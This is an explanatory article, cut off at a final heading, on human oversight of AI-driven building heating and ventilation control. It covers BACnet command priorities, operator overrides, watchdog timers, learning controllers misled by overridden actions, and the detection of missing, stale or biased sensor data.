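# Human oversight and withholding action in AI-driven building control

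## How buildings are controlled and where AI fits

In large buildings, a building automation system controls heating, cooling and ventilation. It is a network of sensors, controllers and operator screens that opens valves, runs fans and records what happened. Engineers program it with a sequence of operations, which is a set of written rules for when equipment switches on and how far it adjusts. Over the last two decades, researchers and some companies have added software that forecasts or learns, mostly to cut energy use and bills. Human oversight of that software covers the ways people limit it, approve its commands, watch it, overrule it and check its record. Withholding action means that the software issues no new command because it lacks adequate data, confidence or permission. Both are more complicated than they sound because a room keeps warming, cooling or filling with exhaled air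 even without a new command.

### From the sensor to the operator's screen

Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, build their review around one real air-handling unit, in a four-storey teaching building at the British Columbia Institute of Technology in Canada. (HVAC is heating, ventilation and air conditioning; PID is the standard family of feedback controllers.) The unit supplies six classrooms and an office area. Fans draw air back from the rooms, and three dampers set how much of it leaves the building, how much recirculates and how much outdoor air joins it. The mixture then passes a filter, a heating coil and a cooling coil. Its temperature before the coils is a weighted average,

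T_mixed = x · T_outdoor + (1 − x) · T_return,

where x is the share of outdoor air. With freezing air outside, 22 °C air coming back from the rooms and one-fifth outdoor air, the coils receive air at 17.6 °C.

Suppose the air leaving the unit should be at 13 °C, which is its setpoint. A sensor in the duct measures the actual temperature, and a local control loop, a fast controller that drives one device towards its setpoint, moves the coil's water valve to reduce the difference, called the error. Most loops in buildings respond to both the present error and the error accumulated so far. They use the accumulated error because a loop that responds only to the present error never fully reaches its setpoint. In such a loop, a disturbance that would shift the temperature by Δ leaves a permanent error of Δ / (1 + K·K_p), where K measures how strongly the equipment responds and K_p how strongly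 the controller does. When K·K_p is 8, a 3 °C disturbance leaves an error of a third of a degree.

But accumulating error causes problems if the plant shuts down at night and the loop stays active, because the error builds up for hours with nothing to correct it. In a simulation by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, eight hours of accumulated error held the valve fully open after the morning restart, and the room overshot its setpoint by more than 6 °C. Disabling the loop while the plant was off kept the overshoot under half a degree. Pausing one layer of the system can therefore let problems build up in the layer below it.

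The supervisory controller is software above the loops that chooses setpoints and equipment states for them to carry out. In a conventional building, it simply executes the sequence of operations. In SMU's *BAS Master Sequence of Operations* (2021), from Southern Methodist University in Texas, for example, the controller adjusts the outdoor-air damper according to the highest carbon dioxide reading among the rooms an air handler serves. It closes the economizer, which cools with outdoor air when the weather allows, if the mixed air drops to 39 °F (about 4 °C), a freeze thermostat trips or the signal that the supply fan is running is lost. Rooms can also signal their needs to central equipment. ASHRAE (2024), the American engineering society for heating and cooling, calls these signals "requests" in an addendum to its guideline on standard control sequences. A room short of air sends a request,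 and the duct-pressure setpoint can rise in response.

The supervisory layer has less control over the chiller plant, which makes the cold water for the cooling coils. In the University of Kentucky's *Sequence of Operation*, the central system only enables or disables the chiller. The chiller starts once a signal confirms that water is flowing through its evaporator, the heat exchanger where the water gives up its heat. The manufacturer's own panel then runs the chiller, holding the returning water at 55 °F (about 13 °C), and the university forbids defeating the factory safeties. The flow check and the factory safeties are interlocks, which are hardwired or local rules that block or force an equipment state regardless of the supervisory controller's commands.

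At the top, the operator's screen shows readings, alarms and past trends, and lets staff change schedules and setpoints or issue an override. An override is a command from a person that replaces the automatic one until it is released or expires. Overrides are older than AI. The US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) gives the "occupancy override input" its own heading in *Sequences of Operation for HVAC Control* (2015), alongside the ordinary timetable. When a person's command conflicts with an automatic one, a priority scheme determines which one the equipment follows.

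### Rules, forecasts and learning

Rule-based control ties a condition to an action. In one ventilation system that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe, the damper was 45% open when carbon dioxide was at or below 750 parts per million, 70% open up to 900, and fully open above that. When concentrations were falling, the thresholds shifted by 100 parts per million to keep the damper from switching back and forth around a limit. Anyone who reads the rule can predict how the damper will move. But the rule cannot act before carbon dioxide rises, and concentrations in that building briefly reached 1,046 parts per million, above the Danish workplace regulator's limit of 1,000, before the extra air took effect.

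A model predictive controller takes the latest measurements and a forecast of weather, occupancy or prices, and uses a model to compute the best plan for the coming hours. It carries out only the first step, then measures again and replans. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers on trials in real buildings and test facilities. Most of the predictive controllers worked in steps of five to 60 minutes and looked two to 24 hours ahead. Most also treated equipment limits as absolute, while many treated room-temperature limits as "soft", meaning that the optimiser may cross them but its calculation adds a penalty when it does. Designers do this so that the calculation always has a solution, but a facility manager who sets a maximum of 25 °C may not realise that the controller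 can let the room get warmer than that.

Reinforcement learning learns actions from measured results. The software tries a setting, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the settings that earn more. A typical reward for a building is

reward = −(w_E × energy cost + w_C × degrees outside the comfort band),

with the two weights fixed by the designer. Nothing in the formula forbids a hot room; it only makes one expensive. Trial and error on live equipment could damage it, or take too long, so every learning team in Khabbazi and colleagues' review first trained its controller in a simulator. Whether predictive control counts as AI is partly a matter of taste. With a hand-built physical model it is conventional engineering, and with a model learned from data the line blurs. The oversight problem is much the same either way.

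### What the AI decides and what it cannot touch

The AI usually works in the supervisory layer. Khabbazi and colleagues counted 154 tests in commercial buildings and 52 in homes. In 109 of the commercial tests and 39 of the home tests, the new controller adjusted setpoints, such as room or supply-air temperature, and the local loops worked to meet them. In the remaining tests, it controlled dampers, valves or compressors directly. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe another option, in which the learning software only tunes the response of an existing loop. They also observe that a loop is rarely replaced completely, because a simple layer underneath still limits commands to what the equipment can handle.

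Interlocks still handle freeze protection, proof of water flow and the manufacturer's safeties. They protect against only a few conditions that someone anticipated, most of them dangerous to machinery. A classroom at 27 °C does not trip an interlock, and neither does an air handler that heats and cools the same air all weekend.

### How long a controller can do nothing

The effect of withholding action depends on what the AI controls. If it writes setpoints and then stops, the local control loops keep working towards the last setpoints, so the heating valve still opens further when a cold front arrives. If it controls the valve directly and then stops, the valve stays in its last position and the room temperature drifts.

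How fast it drifts is a matter of physics. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues use an illustrative room with a time constant τ of 90 minutes, meaning that it completes about 63% of any temperature change in that time. If the change would eventually amount to Δ and people will tolerate a drift of d, the time available with a frozen valve is

t = τ · ln(Δ / (Δ − d)).

For a disturbance that would eventually shift the room temperature by 3 °C and a tolerance of 1 °C, that gives about 36 minutes. If the shift would be less than 1 °C, the room never leaves the tolerance band and the controller could go without acting indefinitely. Heavier buildings have longer time constants, so the time allowed for temperature ranges from minutes to hours.

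Air quality leaves less time to respond. A seated adult breathes out very roughly 18 litres of carbon dioxide an hour. With 25 adults in a 200-cubic-metre classroom and the ventilation stopped, the concentration rises by nearly 40 parts per million each minute, going from 750 to 1,000 in about seven minutes. Pressure differences between rooms change within seconds, such as when someone opens a door. Rooms that rely on pressure to protect people therefore need fast local control, because a supervisory controller on a five-minute cycle is too slow.

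The same arithmetic determines when a reading becomes stale data, meaning it is too old to describe present conditions even if its value looks normal. A temperature reading is usually still good enough to act on after ten minutes, but a carbon dioxide reading from a classroom that has just filled up is not, and a pressure reading of that age is worthless.

A controller that withholds action still leaves the equipment in some state, and the designer has to choose that state. A hold keeps the last command in force. A fallback switches from the AI to the sequence of operations or to a preset equipment state. Narrowed scope keeps the AI running but with fewer devices, or with tighter limits on the same devices. A hold is best suited to short gaps in slow processes.

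### Four things people call human oversight

Someone who says that a building's AI is "under human oversight" may mean any of four arrangements, and they protect against different things.

An engineer can limit the AI beforehand by fixing the range within which it may move a setpoint, or by adding a rule that overrides it. In one simulated air handler that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe, a fixed rule overruled any command from the learned controller that would have pushed carbon dioxide above 1,000 parts per million. Such limits work at any hour and however fast the AI acts, but only against problems that the engineer foresaw.

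In advisory mode, the AI recommends settings and a person decides whether to apply them. A controller that revises one setpoint every hour produces 24 recommendations a day, which a person can consider individually. One that revises it every five minutes produces 288, which is too many to consider, so approval either becomes a formality or slows the controller down.

In supervised control, the AI applies settings itself while a person watches and can take over. This depends on the person noticing a problem in time, which is plausible for a slowly overheating office but not for room pressure.

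Finally, people can review the system's actions afterwards, using logs and energy bills. Review cannot undo those actions, but it catches slow damage that no single command reveals, such as a valve wearing out from constant movement, and it leads to better limits.

Owners often move through these arrangements in stages. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a system designed to monitor passively at first, then suggest adjustments, and finally send setpoints to the equipment. The passive stage is a limited test of the system. Zech, Hammes and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation*, say flatly that shadow trials, in which a new controller runs while the old one stays in control, do not work for heating and cooling. The likely reason is that a room responds only to the commands its equipment carries out. A shadow trial can expose an absurd recommendation,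 but it cannot show how comfortable the room would have been.

### How much runs in real buildings, and how it fails

Most of this research has never been tested in a real building. Khabbazi and colleagues found 2,892 relevant papers on predictive and learned control and classed only 4% as field demonstrations. Learned control has had fewer field tests than predictive control. Of the 206 field tests in their review, 23 used reinforcement learning, three of them in homes. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite a 2020 count by Wang and Hong in which 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for buildings had applied it in a real building. That count is old, and commercial products rarely appear in journals, so actual use is probably wider than these shares suggest. But Khabbazi and colleagues saw no widespread adoption by industry in 2025.

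The trials are also short. Of the commercial tests that reported a duration, 46% lasted less than a week. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite another review, which covered studies that paired buildings with live computer models. Only seven of those studies (14%) ran continuously for more than 12 months, and none ran for more than 24. In one of the better documented cases, Silvestri and colleagues ran a learned controller in a real building for a two-month cooling season. It held indoor temperature 68% better than the best rule-based alternative and used no more energy. This result is encouraging, but the trial did not test how the controller performs in winter or after the building's use changes.

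Zech and colleagues give the fullest account of what goes wrong, drawing on two Austrian projects. One put reinforcement learning into a university building with irregular occupancy and patchy sensors, and the team found a wider gap between simulation and reality than it had expected. They sort failures into three kinds. Some waste energy, as when a system heats and cools at once. Some cause discomfort, such as temperature swings or flickering lights. The resulting loss of trust outlasts the fault, and operators often switch the system off. Others wear out equipment through rapid cycling and abrupt setpoint changes. They judge dangerous failures, such as frozen pipes or equipment fires, to be rare because a building's thermal mass buffers mistakes, interlocks block the worst states and building codes require further protection.

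That judgement is believable for an office, but it is not a measured rate. Zech and colleagues call their work an experience paper, claim no formal empirical method and give no failure counts. They also limit their claims to heating, cooling, ventilation and lighting. Two of the three protections they name are weaker in a hospital isolation room, because thermal mass does not steady air pressure and an interlock that protects a fan does not necessarily protect the people breathing the air it moves.

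## How a human command takes precedence

An operator can override an AI's fan speed without switching the AI off. In buildings that use BACnet (ASHRAE Standard 135), the common communication protocol for building automation, both commands can be in place at once, and the fan follows the one with the higher priority. BACnet reserves no priority level for AI, so an AI's commands are ranked with those from schedules, conventional programs and people.

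### Sixteen slots for each point

A point is a single value in the system, such as a fan speed or a temperature setpoint. Each point that accepts ranked commands has a priority array, a list of sixteen slots. A slot holds either a command or NULL, which means that it is empty. Slot 1 has the highest priority and slot 16 the lowest, so the smaller number wins. That numbering is easy to misread, and ASHRAE (2024) issued an addendum to clarify what "highest" and "lowest" mean. The rule itself is short:

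value in force = the command in slot k, where k is the lowest-numbered slot that is not NULL.

If all sixteen slots are empty, the point takes a preset value called the relinquish default, according to *Command Prioritization*, a page from the OPC Foundation, an industrial standards body. To release a command, a person or program writes NULL to the slot that holds it, according to *Command prioritization* from Beckhoff, a maker of control equipment. A zero in the operator's slot instead commands the fan to stop and blocks any commands in lower-priority slots.

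The standard assigns a purpose to five of the levels. *What is a BACnet priority array?*, published by Chipkin, a company that sells protocol software, reproduces the table: level 1 is manual life safety, 2 is automatic life safety, 5 is critical equipment control, 6 is minimum on/off and 8 is manual operator. The other eleven are available for any use. An operator at level 8 therefore outranks an AI at any level from 9 to 16, but not every automatic control. Frost protection can be assigned to level 5, and level 6 can keep a compressor off for its minimum rest period even if the operator commands it to run.

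Vendors use the priority levels differently. Beckhoff's *Priority controller* gives an example in which level 7 is for a person at the control cabinet and level 15 is for the ordinary control program. Johnson Controls' *Command Priority Levels* (2022) uses level 7 for a "heavy equipment delay". Whoever adds an AI to a building with both makes of equipment has to find out what each level means in that building before choosing one for the AI.

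The protocol has also done little to stop a badly configured program from violating the ranking. The standard added authentication and authorization, which check who is writing and whether they are allowed to, in November 2024 (ASHRAE, 2025). On older equipment, an AI that uses an operator's account might write at level 8, and its next command would then overwrite the operator's. A gateway that passes the AI's commands only at the AI's assigned level is a better safeguard than a setting in the AI's own software.

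### One fan, three commands

For example, a fan has a relinquish default of 30%. The AI writes at level 15, the operator at level 8 and the fire alarm system at level 2. The building's fire plan requires the fan to stop. The other thirteen levels stay empty.

| Time | Event | Slot 2 | Slot 8 | Slot 15 | Fan speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | No commands | NULL | NULL | NULL | 30% |
| 14:05 | AI writes 55% | NULL | NULL | 55% | 55% |
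| 14:07 | Operator writes 80% | NULL | 80% | 55% | 80% |
| 14:10 | AI recalculates and writes 50% | NULL | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| 14:20 | Fire alarm system writes 0% | 0% | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 14:50 | Fire alarm system writes NULL | NULL | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| 15:30 | Operator writes NULL | NULL | NULL | 50% | 50% |
| 16:00 | AI writes NULL | NULL | NULL | NULL | 30% |

At 14:10 the AI's new command enters its slot but doesn't change the fan speed. When the fire command ends at 14:50, the fan returns to the operator's 80%, whether or not the operator is still in the building. When the operator releases the override, the fan goes to 50%, the AI's latest value, rather than the 55% in force before the override. A firefighter's manual command would go in slot 1 and take priority over all of these.

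The order of release matters less than one might expect. If the operator had written NULL at 14:30, during the fire command, the fan would have stayed at zero until 14:50 and then gone straight to 50%.

Newer equipment can also record who wrote each command and when. ASHRAE added information on the source of a value in December 2014. Under an ASHRAE (2024) interpretation of the standard, the source shown for a point is that of the slot in force, or "None" when the relinquish default applies. In a correction to the standard, ASHRAE (2020) notes that a release resets the point's last command time. At 14:50 in the example, that time would change to 14:50, although the operator wrote the command at 14:07. A search for old overrides therefore has to use the separate list of times for each slot, which would still show 14:07.

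### When the AI stops without letting go

If the AI crashes at 14:06, its 55% fan speed command stays in slot 15, because a command remains in place after the program that wrote it stops. It still blocks any command in slot 16, and the operator's screen shows an ordinary fan speed.

This persistence is often useful. The BACnet Journal (2022) recommends fan drives with their own pressure loop because they can keep the air moving at the last good setpoint if the controller above them fails. But that setpoint suited the conditions when the controller failed, and it becomes less suitable as the building fills, empties or warms up.

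A watchdog timer limits how long that can last. The AI restarts the countdown after each completed calculation. If the AI fails, the timer reaches zero and writes NULL to the AI's slot, releasing the AI's command. What runs after that release is a separate design decision. BACnet includes a suitable building block, the Timer object. Chipkin's *What the Timer Object Is* describes it as a countdown that can write preset values to other points, at a chosen priority, whenever its state changes. Engineers can configure it to release a command, and an ASHRAE (2020) interpretation deals with a timer set to do so on every change from its running state. A watchdog should release the AI's command only when it expires, because releasing on every restart would erase the command each cycle.

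The watchdog timer has to run in a controller near the equipment, because a timer on the AI's server can fail in the same crash as the AI. It also has to reset only when it receives newly calculated setpoints. Some programs keep sending a regular "alive" signal from one part of the code after the part that calculates setpoints has frozen, and a timer that accepts that signal will never expire.

If the AI runs on a five-minute cycle, a 15-minute watchdog timer allows two missed cycles. That is short enough for the room that could tolerate a frozen valve for 36 minutes, but too long for the unventilated classroom that reached its carbon dioxide limit in seven minutes. The watchdog also detects only missing writes, so it will not trip if the AI keeps writing a bad setpoint every five minutes.

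### Overrides with no end date

A command in slot 8 does not expire on its own. The operator who set the fan to 80% because a meeting room was stuffy has to remember to release the command, and people often forget. Until someone releases it, the AI keeps calculating speeds that have no effect on the fan.

The same kind of timer can release the operator's slot after a fixed period. The right period depends on the reason for the override. A stuffy meeting may justify two hours and a failed sensor several days, so the operator should be able to choose the period within limits and extend it before it ends. The system should also give a warning before the override expires, because the fan will then jump to whatever value the AI last wrote. Technicians repairing a fan need an isolating switch with a lock to keep it still, and should not rely on a software override.

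### Two programs in one slot

The priority array ranks commands in different slots, but within a slot the latest write replaces the earlier one. Commands can easily end up in the same slot by accident. According to Beckhoff's manual, a write with no stated priority goes to level 16. Schneider Electric's EcoStruxure building software also writes values at level 16 by default (Schneider Electric, 2020).

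If a schedule and an AI both write to slot 16, they can overwrite each other's commands. For example, at 18:00 the schedule writes 0% to stop the fan for the night. At 18:05 the AI writes 40%, and the fan starts again. The schedule doesn't write again until morning, so the fan runs all night. If the AI writes NULL to hand control back, it empties the slot and does not restore the schedule's last command.

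Giving the schedule and the AI separate slots prevents both problems. With the schedule at 16 and the AI at 15, the schedule's current command takes effect when the AI releases its own. But the AI outranks the schedule while it is active, so if the night shutdown is supposed to bind the AI, the schedule needs a higher priority than the AI. ASHRAE (2024) requires certain devices to let the installer change the priority at which a schedule writes to ranked points.

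Some points have no priority array, so all programs effectively share a single slot and there is no earlier command to recover. A 2019 change to the standard still requires devices to accept a NULL written to such a point to release it. A successful reply to a release therefore does not prove that anything else has taken over, and an AI that uses these points needs to send an explicit command to hand control back.

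### The switch on the equipment

Many pumps and fans have a hand-off-auto switch on the motor's control panel. In "auto" the equipment follows the building automation system, in "off" it stays stopped, and in "hand" it runs under local control. The switch acts after the priority array, so in "hand" even a level 1 command from the network may have no effect. The switch lets a technician take over within seconds, without a password or a working network.

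Cx Associates' *The Hand-Off-Auto (HOA) Switch and Efficiency* (2014) gives an example from conventional automation. Ben Fowler, an engineer at the firm, had helped commission an efficient chiller plant and was set up to receive its alarms on his phone, but none had come all summer. When he visited, the chiller was running well, but all four of its pumps, rated at 70 horsepower together, were in "hand" and near full speed. An operator had apparently switched them over during an earlier problem, and Fowler thought they might have run that way for months. This is a single anecdote and includes no energy bill, but it illustrates why an absence of alarms is weak evidence that the automation is controlling the equipment.

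Fowler suggests an alarm for any equipment not in "auto", but warns that operators who already receive too many alarms may miss it. He also suggests software that detects a drop in efficiency, and an easily reached button that overrides the equipment through the automation system, with the override expiring after, say, 24 hours. He rightly insists that operators must keep the ability to override, because an operator who cannot take over quickly will find a cruder way to do it.

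The alarm requires status read-back, a signal from the equipment that reports what it is actually doing. The reply to a write command is not enough. Under ASHRAE's 2024 addendum on priorities, for example, a light that receives a "toggle" command at too low a priority reports success and leaves its priority array unchanged. Reading the point afterwards shows which command took precedence in the software, but not whether the motor responded. Confirming that takes a contact on the switch, the drive's own report of its mode, or a measurement of speed, power or flow.

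The requested value and the value in use can also differ on equipment with its own control panel. *Priority assignment*, a chiller manual on ManualsLib, describes a machine that ignores the BACnet priority value when someone sets the machine to local mode. The machine provides one point for the requested value and another for the value in use. An AI that reads only the requested value will conclude that the chiller has followed its command, even in local mode.

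### What a learning controller should record

A fixed program that misses an override usually does limited harm, because it measures the room again at the next step and recalculates. A controller that learns while it runs can let the mistake affect later decisions, because it learns from records of the conditions before an action, the action itself and the conditions afterwards. If the record contains the action that the controller chose, but the equipment did something else, the controller links the resulting conditions to the wrong action.

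Suppose that a room cools by 0.02 °C an hour for each percentage point of fan speed. The AI chooses 55%, the operator's override holds the fan at 80%, and the room cools by 1.6 °C in an hour. A log that pairs this cooling with 55% gives an effect of about 0.029 °C per point. In general,

learned effect = true effect × (implemented action ÷ chosen action),

which here is 45% too high. After the operator releases the fan, the AI chooses 55% again, predicts 1.6 °C of cooling and gets 1.1 °C. The room is too warm, and the cause is an override that ended some time ago.

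*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes a version of this problem that arose without an operator. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues tested both kinds of controller in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana, heated by a heat pump with electric backup. Each hour the controller planned the next 24 hours and sent the thermostat a new setpoint. The occupants wanted 18 °C from midnight to 6 a.m. and 20 °C for the rest of the day. A fixed safety rule prohibited setpoints below 17 °C.

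The team ran the predictive controller in early 2023, alternating it with ordinary thermostat operation, and the learning controller in January and February 2025. After removing incomplete days, they had 23 days of data for each controller and 65 for the thermostat alone. The learning controller began by imitating the thermostat's past behaviour, then updated its priorities and its model of the house, mostly once a day.

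| | Thermostat alone | Predictive control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Estimated share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |
| Energy saved, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Energy saved, adjusted for indoor–outdoor difference | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |

The higher saving from reinforcement learning is not evidence that it was the better controller, because the difference from predictive control was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence intervals were about 4% to 31% for predictive control and 3% to 38% for learning. Much of the saving also came from keeping the house cooler, as the last row shows. The occupants reported discomfort three times under the learning controller, once on its second day, and the estimated share of people dissatisfied exceeded the 10% that practitioners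 usually accept. The comparison covers one house in two different winters, so it cannot settle which method is better in general.

The controller's learned model was odd in places, and came to imply, for example, that sunshine cooled the house. Mulayim and colleagues offer two possible reasons: the controller never experimented to gather more informative data, and its planned actions differed from what the heat pump did. It planned in kilowatts but could only send a temperature, rounded to the nearest half degree. The thermostat then used its own sensor, in a different place from the controller's, and often stopped the heating early. Communication or measurement failures also interrupted the learning controller five times, for about seven days in all.

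They advise reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before learning from an hour's data, and dropping any record in which the chosen and implemented actions differ. The reasoning is sound, but they did not run the controller with and without this filter, so its benefit is unmeasured. Reading the setpoint back would also have missed the early stops, since the thermostat had accepted the setpoint correctly. Only the measured electric power could show that the heat pump had done less than planned.

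Dropping records also has a drawback, because people override equipment on unusual days, and a controller that discards those hours learns least about the conditions in which people step in. If the log includes the fan's actual speed, the controller can keep the hour and learn from the operator's 80% setting.

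## Detecting missing, stale and wrong sensor data

An AI can record every command correctly and still run a building badly if its sensor readings are wrong. Research on AI controllers pays little attention to this problem. Ali and Motuzienė (2025), in *Data Challenges in AI-Driven HVAC Systems*, examined 36 studies of deep-learning and hybrid models and found that 69% did not discuss data quality. They included only studies whose data were public or available on request, so the share may be higher across the field.

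### Sensor faults and their tests

A missing reading is the easiest fault to detect if the gap is left empty. Software compares the number of readings in each cycle with the expected number. This check misses any gap that a driver or gateway has already filled with a number. Zero is a common filler, and 0 °C is a plausible outdoor temperature in January. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) report in *From Data to Valves*, which describes a learning control system for hotels, that filling sparse gaps with the median instead of zero was one of the changes that materially altered their results.

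A broken wire often produces an extreme value instead of a gap in the data. A range test catches impossible values, such as 150 °C in a ventilation duct. But the hotel system clips temperatures to the edge of the allowed range. If that range ended at 50 °C, the 150 °C reading would become 50 °C, which is still wrong but no longer looks impossible.

A control system can detect stale data by comparing each reading's age (the current time minus the time of measurement) with a limit, which has to be shorter for carbon dioxide than for room temperature. The test fails if a gateway stamps readings with the time it forwarded them, because a noon reading forwarded at three o'clock then looks new. It also raises false alarms for devices that report only when a value changes, unless they send additional readings at fixed intervals.

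A stuck sensor keeps sending the same value with fresh timestamps. *Development of FDD-ON* (2026), which defines a vocabulary for faults in air-distribution systems, calls this a "freeze". The usual test is the variance over a window of n readings,

s² = (1/n) · Σ (T_i − T_average)²,

with an alarm when s² is close to zero. It works best when the value ought to be moving, for example after a heating valve has opened. In a well-controlled room, a sensor that rounds to half a degree may correctly show a flat line for hours. A stuck sensor with some electrical noise on its line, on the other hand, has enough variance to pass.

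A rate-of-change test catches sudden jumps, but its limit is hard to set. In *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, Saad Saoud (2026) simulated ventilation control with readings 15 minutes apart. One controller rejected any carbon dioxide reading that had jumped by more than 800 parts per million. The classroom of 25 adults with its ventilation stopped would gain about 560 parts per million in 15 minutes, so a limit of 500 would have rejected a true reading when the room needed air.

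None of these tests detects drift. A sensor whose error grows by 0.01 °C a day is off by 2 °C after 200 days, but its readings stay fresh, in range and moving normally. Detecting drift requires a reference outside the sensor. For carbon dioxide sensors, the outdoor level can serve as the reference, because the concentration in an empty, ventilated building falls towards it overnight. If the nightly minimum rises slowly over several weeks, the sensor is probably drifting. This doesn't work in a hospital, which never empties. For temperature sensors, the reference is usually a neighbouring sensor or a physical balance, but two sensors of the same model and age can drift together.

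The hardest fault to find is a reading that is wrong by a steady, believable amount, which engineers call bias.

### How a control loop hides bias

Suppose a supply-air sensor reads 2 °C too high and the setpoint is 13 °C. The local control loop opens the cooling valve until the sensor reads 13 °C, when the air is actually at 11 °C. The operator's screen shows the temperature at its setpoint, and the only visible sign of a problem is that the valve is open further than the weather would justify.

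Chahine and Noura (2026) explain in *BRICK-Automated Virtual Temperature Sensors for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Discrimination* that checking sensors one at a time fails because an error may not be visible in the faulty sensor's own readings. They cite simulations by Granderson and colleagues in which a 2 °C error in a room sensor showed up in the position of the cooling valve and not in the recorded room temperature.

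Comparing two sensors can reveal bias, but working sensors can also give different readings. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), apparently an earlier account of the Indiana house trial, reports that the controllers used a return-air temperature sensor instead of the thermostat's sensor because it had finer resolution and better reflected the whole house. An alarm based on the difference between the two readings would first need a record of their normal difference.

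Small errors may also go undetected. In simulated tests for *Indoor thermal comfort management* (2025), a model of indoor temperature reliably detected a degraded sensor only when the noise exceeded ±2.0 °C. The model was built to keep predicting despite noisy readings, and this tolerance made moderate faults hard to detect.

### Checking a sensor with the mixing balance

An air handler offers a physical check because its mixed-air temperature has to agree with the temperatures of the two streams that went into it. With x again as the share of outdoor air, the disagreement, or residual, is

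r = T_mixed, measured − [x · T_outdoor + (1 − x) · T_return].

Even healthy equipment leaves some residual. If each temperature sensor has a typical error of σ_T and the share x has a typical error of σ_x, the typical residual is

σ_r = √{σ_T² · [1 + x² + (1 − x)²] + (T_outdoor − T_return)² · σ_x²}.

A reasonable alarm limit is twice σ_r. In the example below, the mixed-air sensor is stuck at 22 °C. The outdoor share is 20%, σ_T is 0.3 °C and σ_x is 0.05.

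| | Cold day | Mild day |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor air | 0 °C | 20 °C |
| Return air | 22 °C | 22 °C |
| Mixed air according to the balance | 17.6 °C | 21.6 °C |
| Mixed air according to the frozen sensor | 22.0 °C | 22.0 °C |
| Residual | 4.4 °C | 0.4 °C |
| Alarm limit | 2.3 °C | 0.8 °C |
| Alarm? | Yes | No |

On the mild day, the two air streams are so close in temperature that any mixture of them is near 22 °C, so the frozen sensor is nearly right. Mild weather also makes it harder to detect a mixed-air probe that sits in the return stream or a damper in the wrong position. However, a sensor that constantly reads 3 °C too high leaves a residual of 3 °C in either weather, and this is easier to detect on the mild day because the alarm limit is lower.

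The outdoor share has to come from an independent source, ideally airflow measurements. Damper position is a poor substitute, since a damper that is 20% open rarely admits 20% outdoor air. Some systems calculate the share from the temperatures themselves,

x = (T_mixed − T_return) / (T_outdoor − T_return),

but then the balance holds automatically, and the only test left is whether x lies between 0 and 1. The calculation is also fragile in mild weather. With 20 °C outside and 22 °C returning, an error of 0.3 °C in the mixed-air reading moves x by 0.15, so a true share of 20% could come out as 5% or 35%.

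An alarm also doesn't identify which component is at fault. On the cold day, a reading of 22 °C is equally consistent with a frozen sensor and a shut outdoor-air damper. If the damper is shut, the sensor is right and the rooms are getting no fresh air. Rising carbon dioxide would suggest that the damper is the problem. Chahine and Noura compare each damper's or valve's command with its reported position, because a stuck damper doesn't follow its command, but a damper still does when a sensor is biased. In their simulated data, this comparison completely separated sensor faults from mechanical ones.

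They also found the balance ineffective against bias in the supply-air sensor, which is downstream of the mixing point and does not appear in the equation. Engineers have written broader rule sets that combine several such balances. One rule set, APAR, has 28 rules, but someone has to configure it by hand for each air handler.

### Filling in a reading

The simplest way to fill in a missing reading is to reuse the last one. This works for short gaps when the measured value changes slowly, but it becomes less reliable as the gap grows. In the unventilated classroom, a carbon dioxide reading that is five minutes old could be nearly 190 parts per million too low. A cooling controller tested by Google and Trane replaces a missing reading with an earlier one only if the earlier one is recent.

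Interpolation draws a line between the readings on either side of a gap. One of the studies that Ali and Motuzienė reviewed used it to fill in missing quarter-hours of outdoor temperature and humidity. It suits historical records, but a live controller cannot interpolate because the reading after the gap does not exist yet. A model trained and tested on interpolated data can perform better in tests than in use, because each filled value depends on a later reading.

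The hotel system of Ali and colleagues fills gaps from each unit's daily pattern. It divides the day into 288 five-minute slots and remembers a typical value for each sensor in each slot. When a real reading arrives, it updates that slot:

new memory = ½ · reading + ½ · old memory.

The system therefore fills a gap at three in the afternoon with a value based on recent afternoons. The estimate will be poor on an unusual day, such as one when a conference fills a normally quiet floor. Repaired values never enter the memory, so the system doesn't base new estimates on earlier ones.

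A redundant sensor gives a real measurement in place of an estimate. If two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. With three, software can take the middle value. Mattera, Quevedo and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Method for Fault Detection and Diagnostics in Ventilation Units* that duplicate hardware costs money and takes up space. A portable sensor is a cheaper compromise. Chahine and Noura describe a system by Smagulova and Cerpa in which a technician takes a 30-minute reference measurement with a smartphone app, an air-speed meter and a Bluetooth thermometer. The system classified room-temperature sensor faults with 99.57% accuracy on data from a real building, but each check requires a site visit.

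A virtual sensor estimates one quantity from other measurements. Mattera and colleagues derive theirs from physical relations inside the ventilation unit, much as the mixing balance predicts the mixed-air temperature. For each temperature sensor, Chahine and Noura's software looks up the related sensors in BRICK, a standard format for describing a building's equipment, and trains a prediction model on data from fault-free operation. Typical errors were between 0.07 and 0.55 °C for sensors inside an air handler and its rooms, but the error for outdoor temperature was over 9 °C because the weather does not depend on what happens inside the building.

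One method finds faults by comparing each real sensor with its virtual version. Its performance was measured as the probability that a faulty period scores as more abnormal than a healthy one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Even for a 2 °C bias in the supply-air sensor, the result was 0.9992. The biased sensor always ranked first or second among the sensors suspected of being faulty.

These results are from simulated equipment with a clean training period. In a real building, if a sensor was already biased during training, its virtual version would reproduce the bias. Chahine and Noura also could not test outdoor-temperature faults, which matter for the mixing balance, because the dataset's files for those faults were copies of the fault-free data. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note more generally that predicting a faulty sensor's reading from healthy sensors requires redundant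 sensing, which a small building with one thermostat lacks.

### Why a repaired value needs a label

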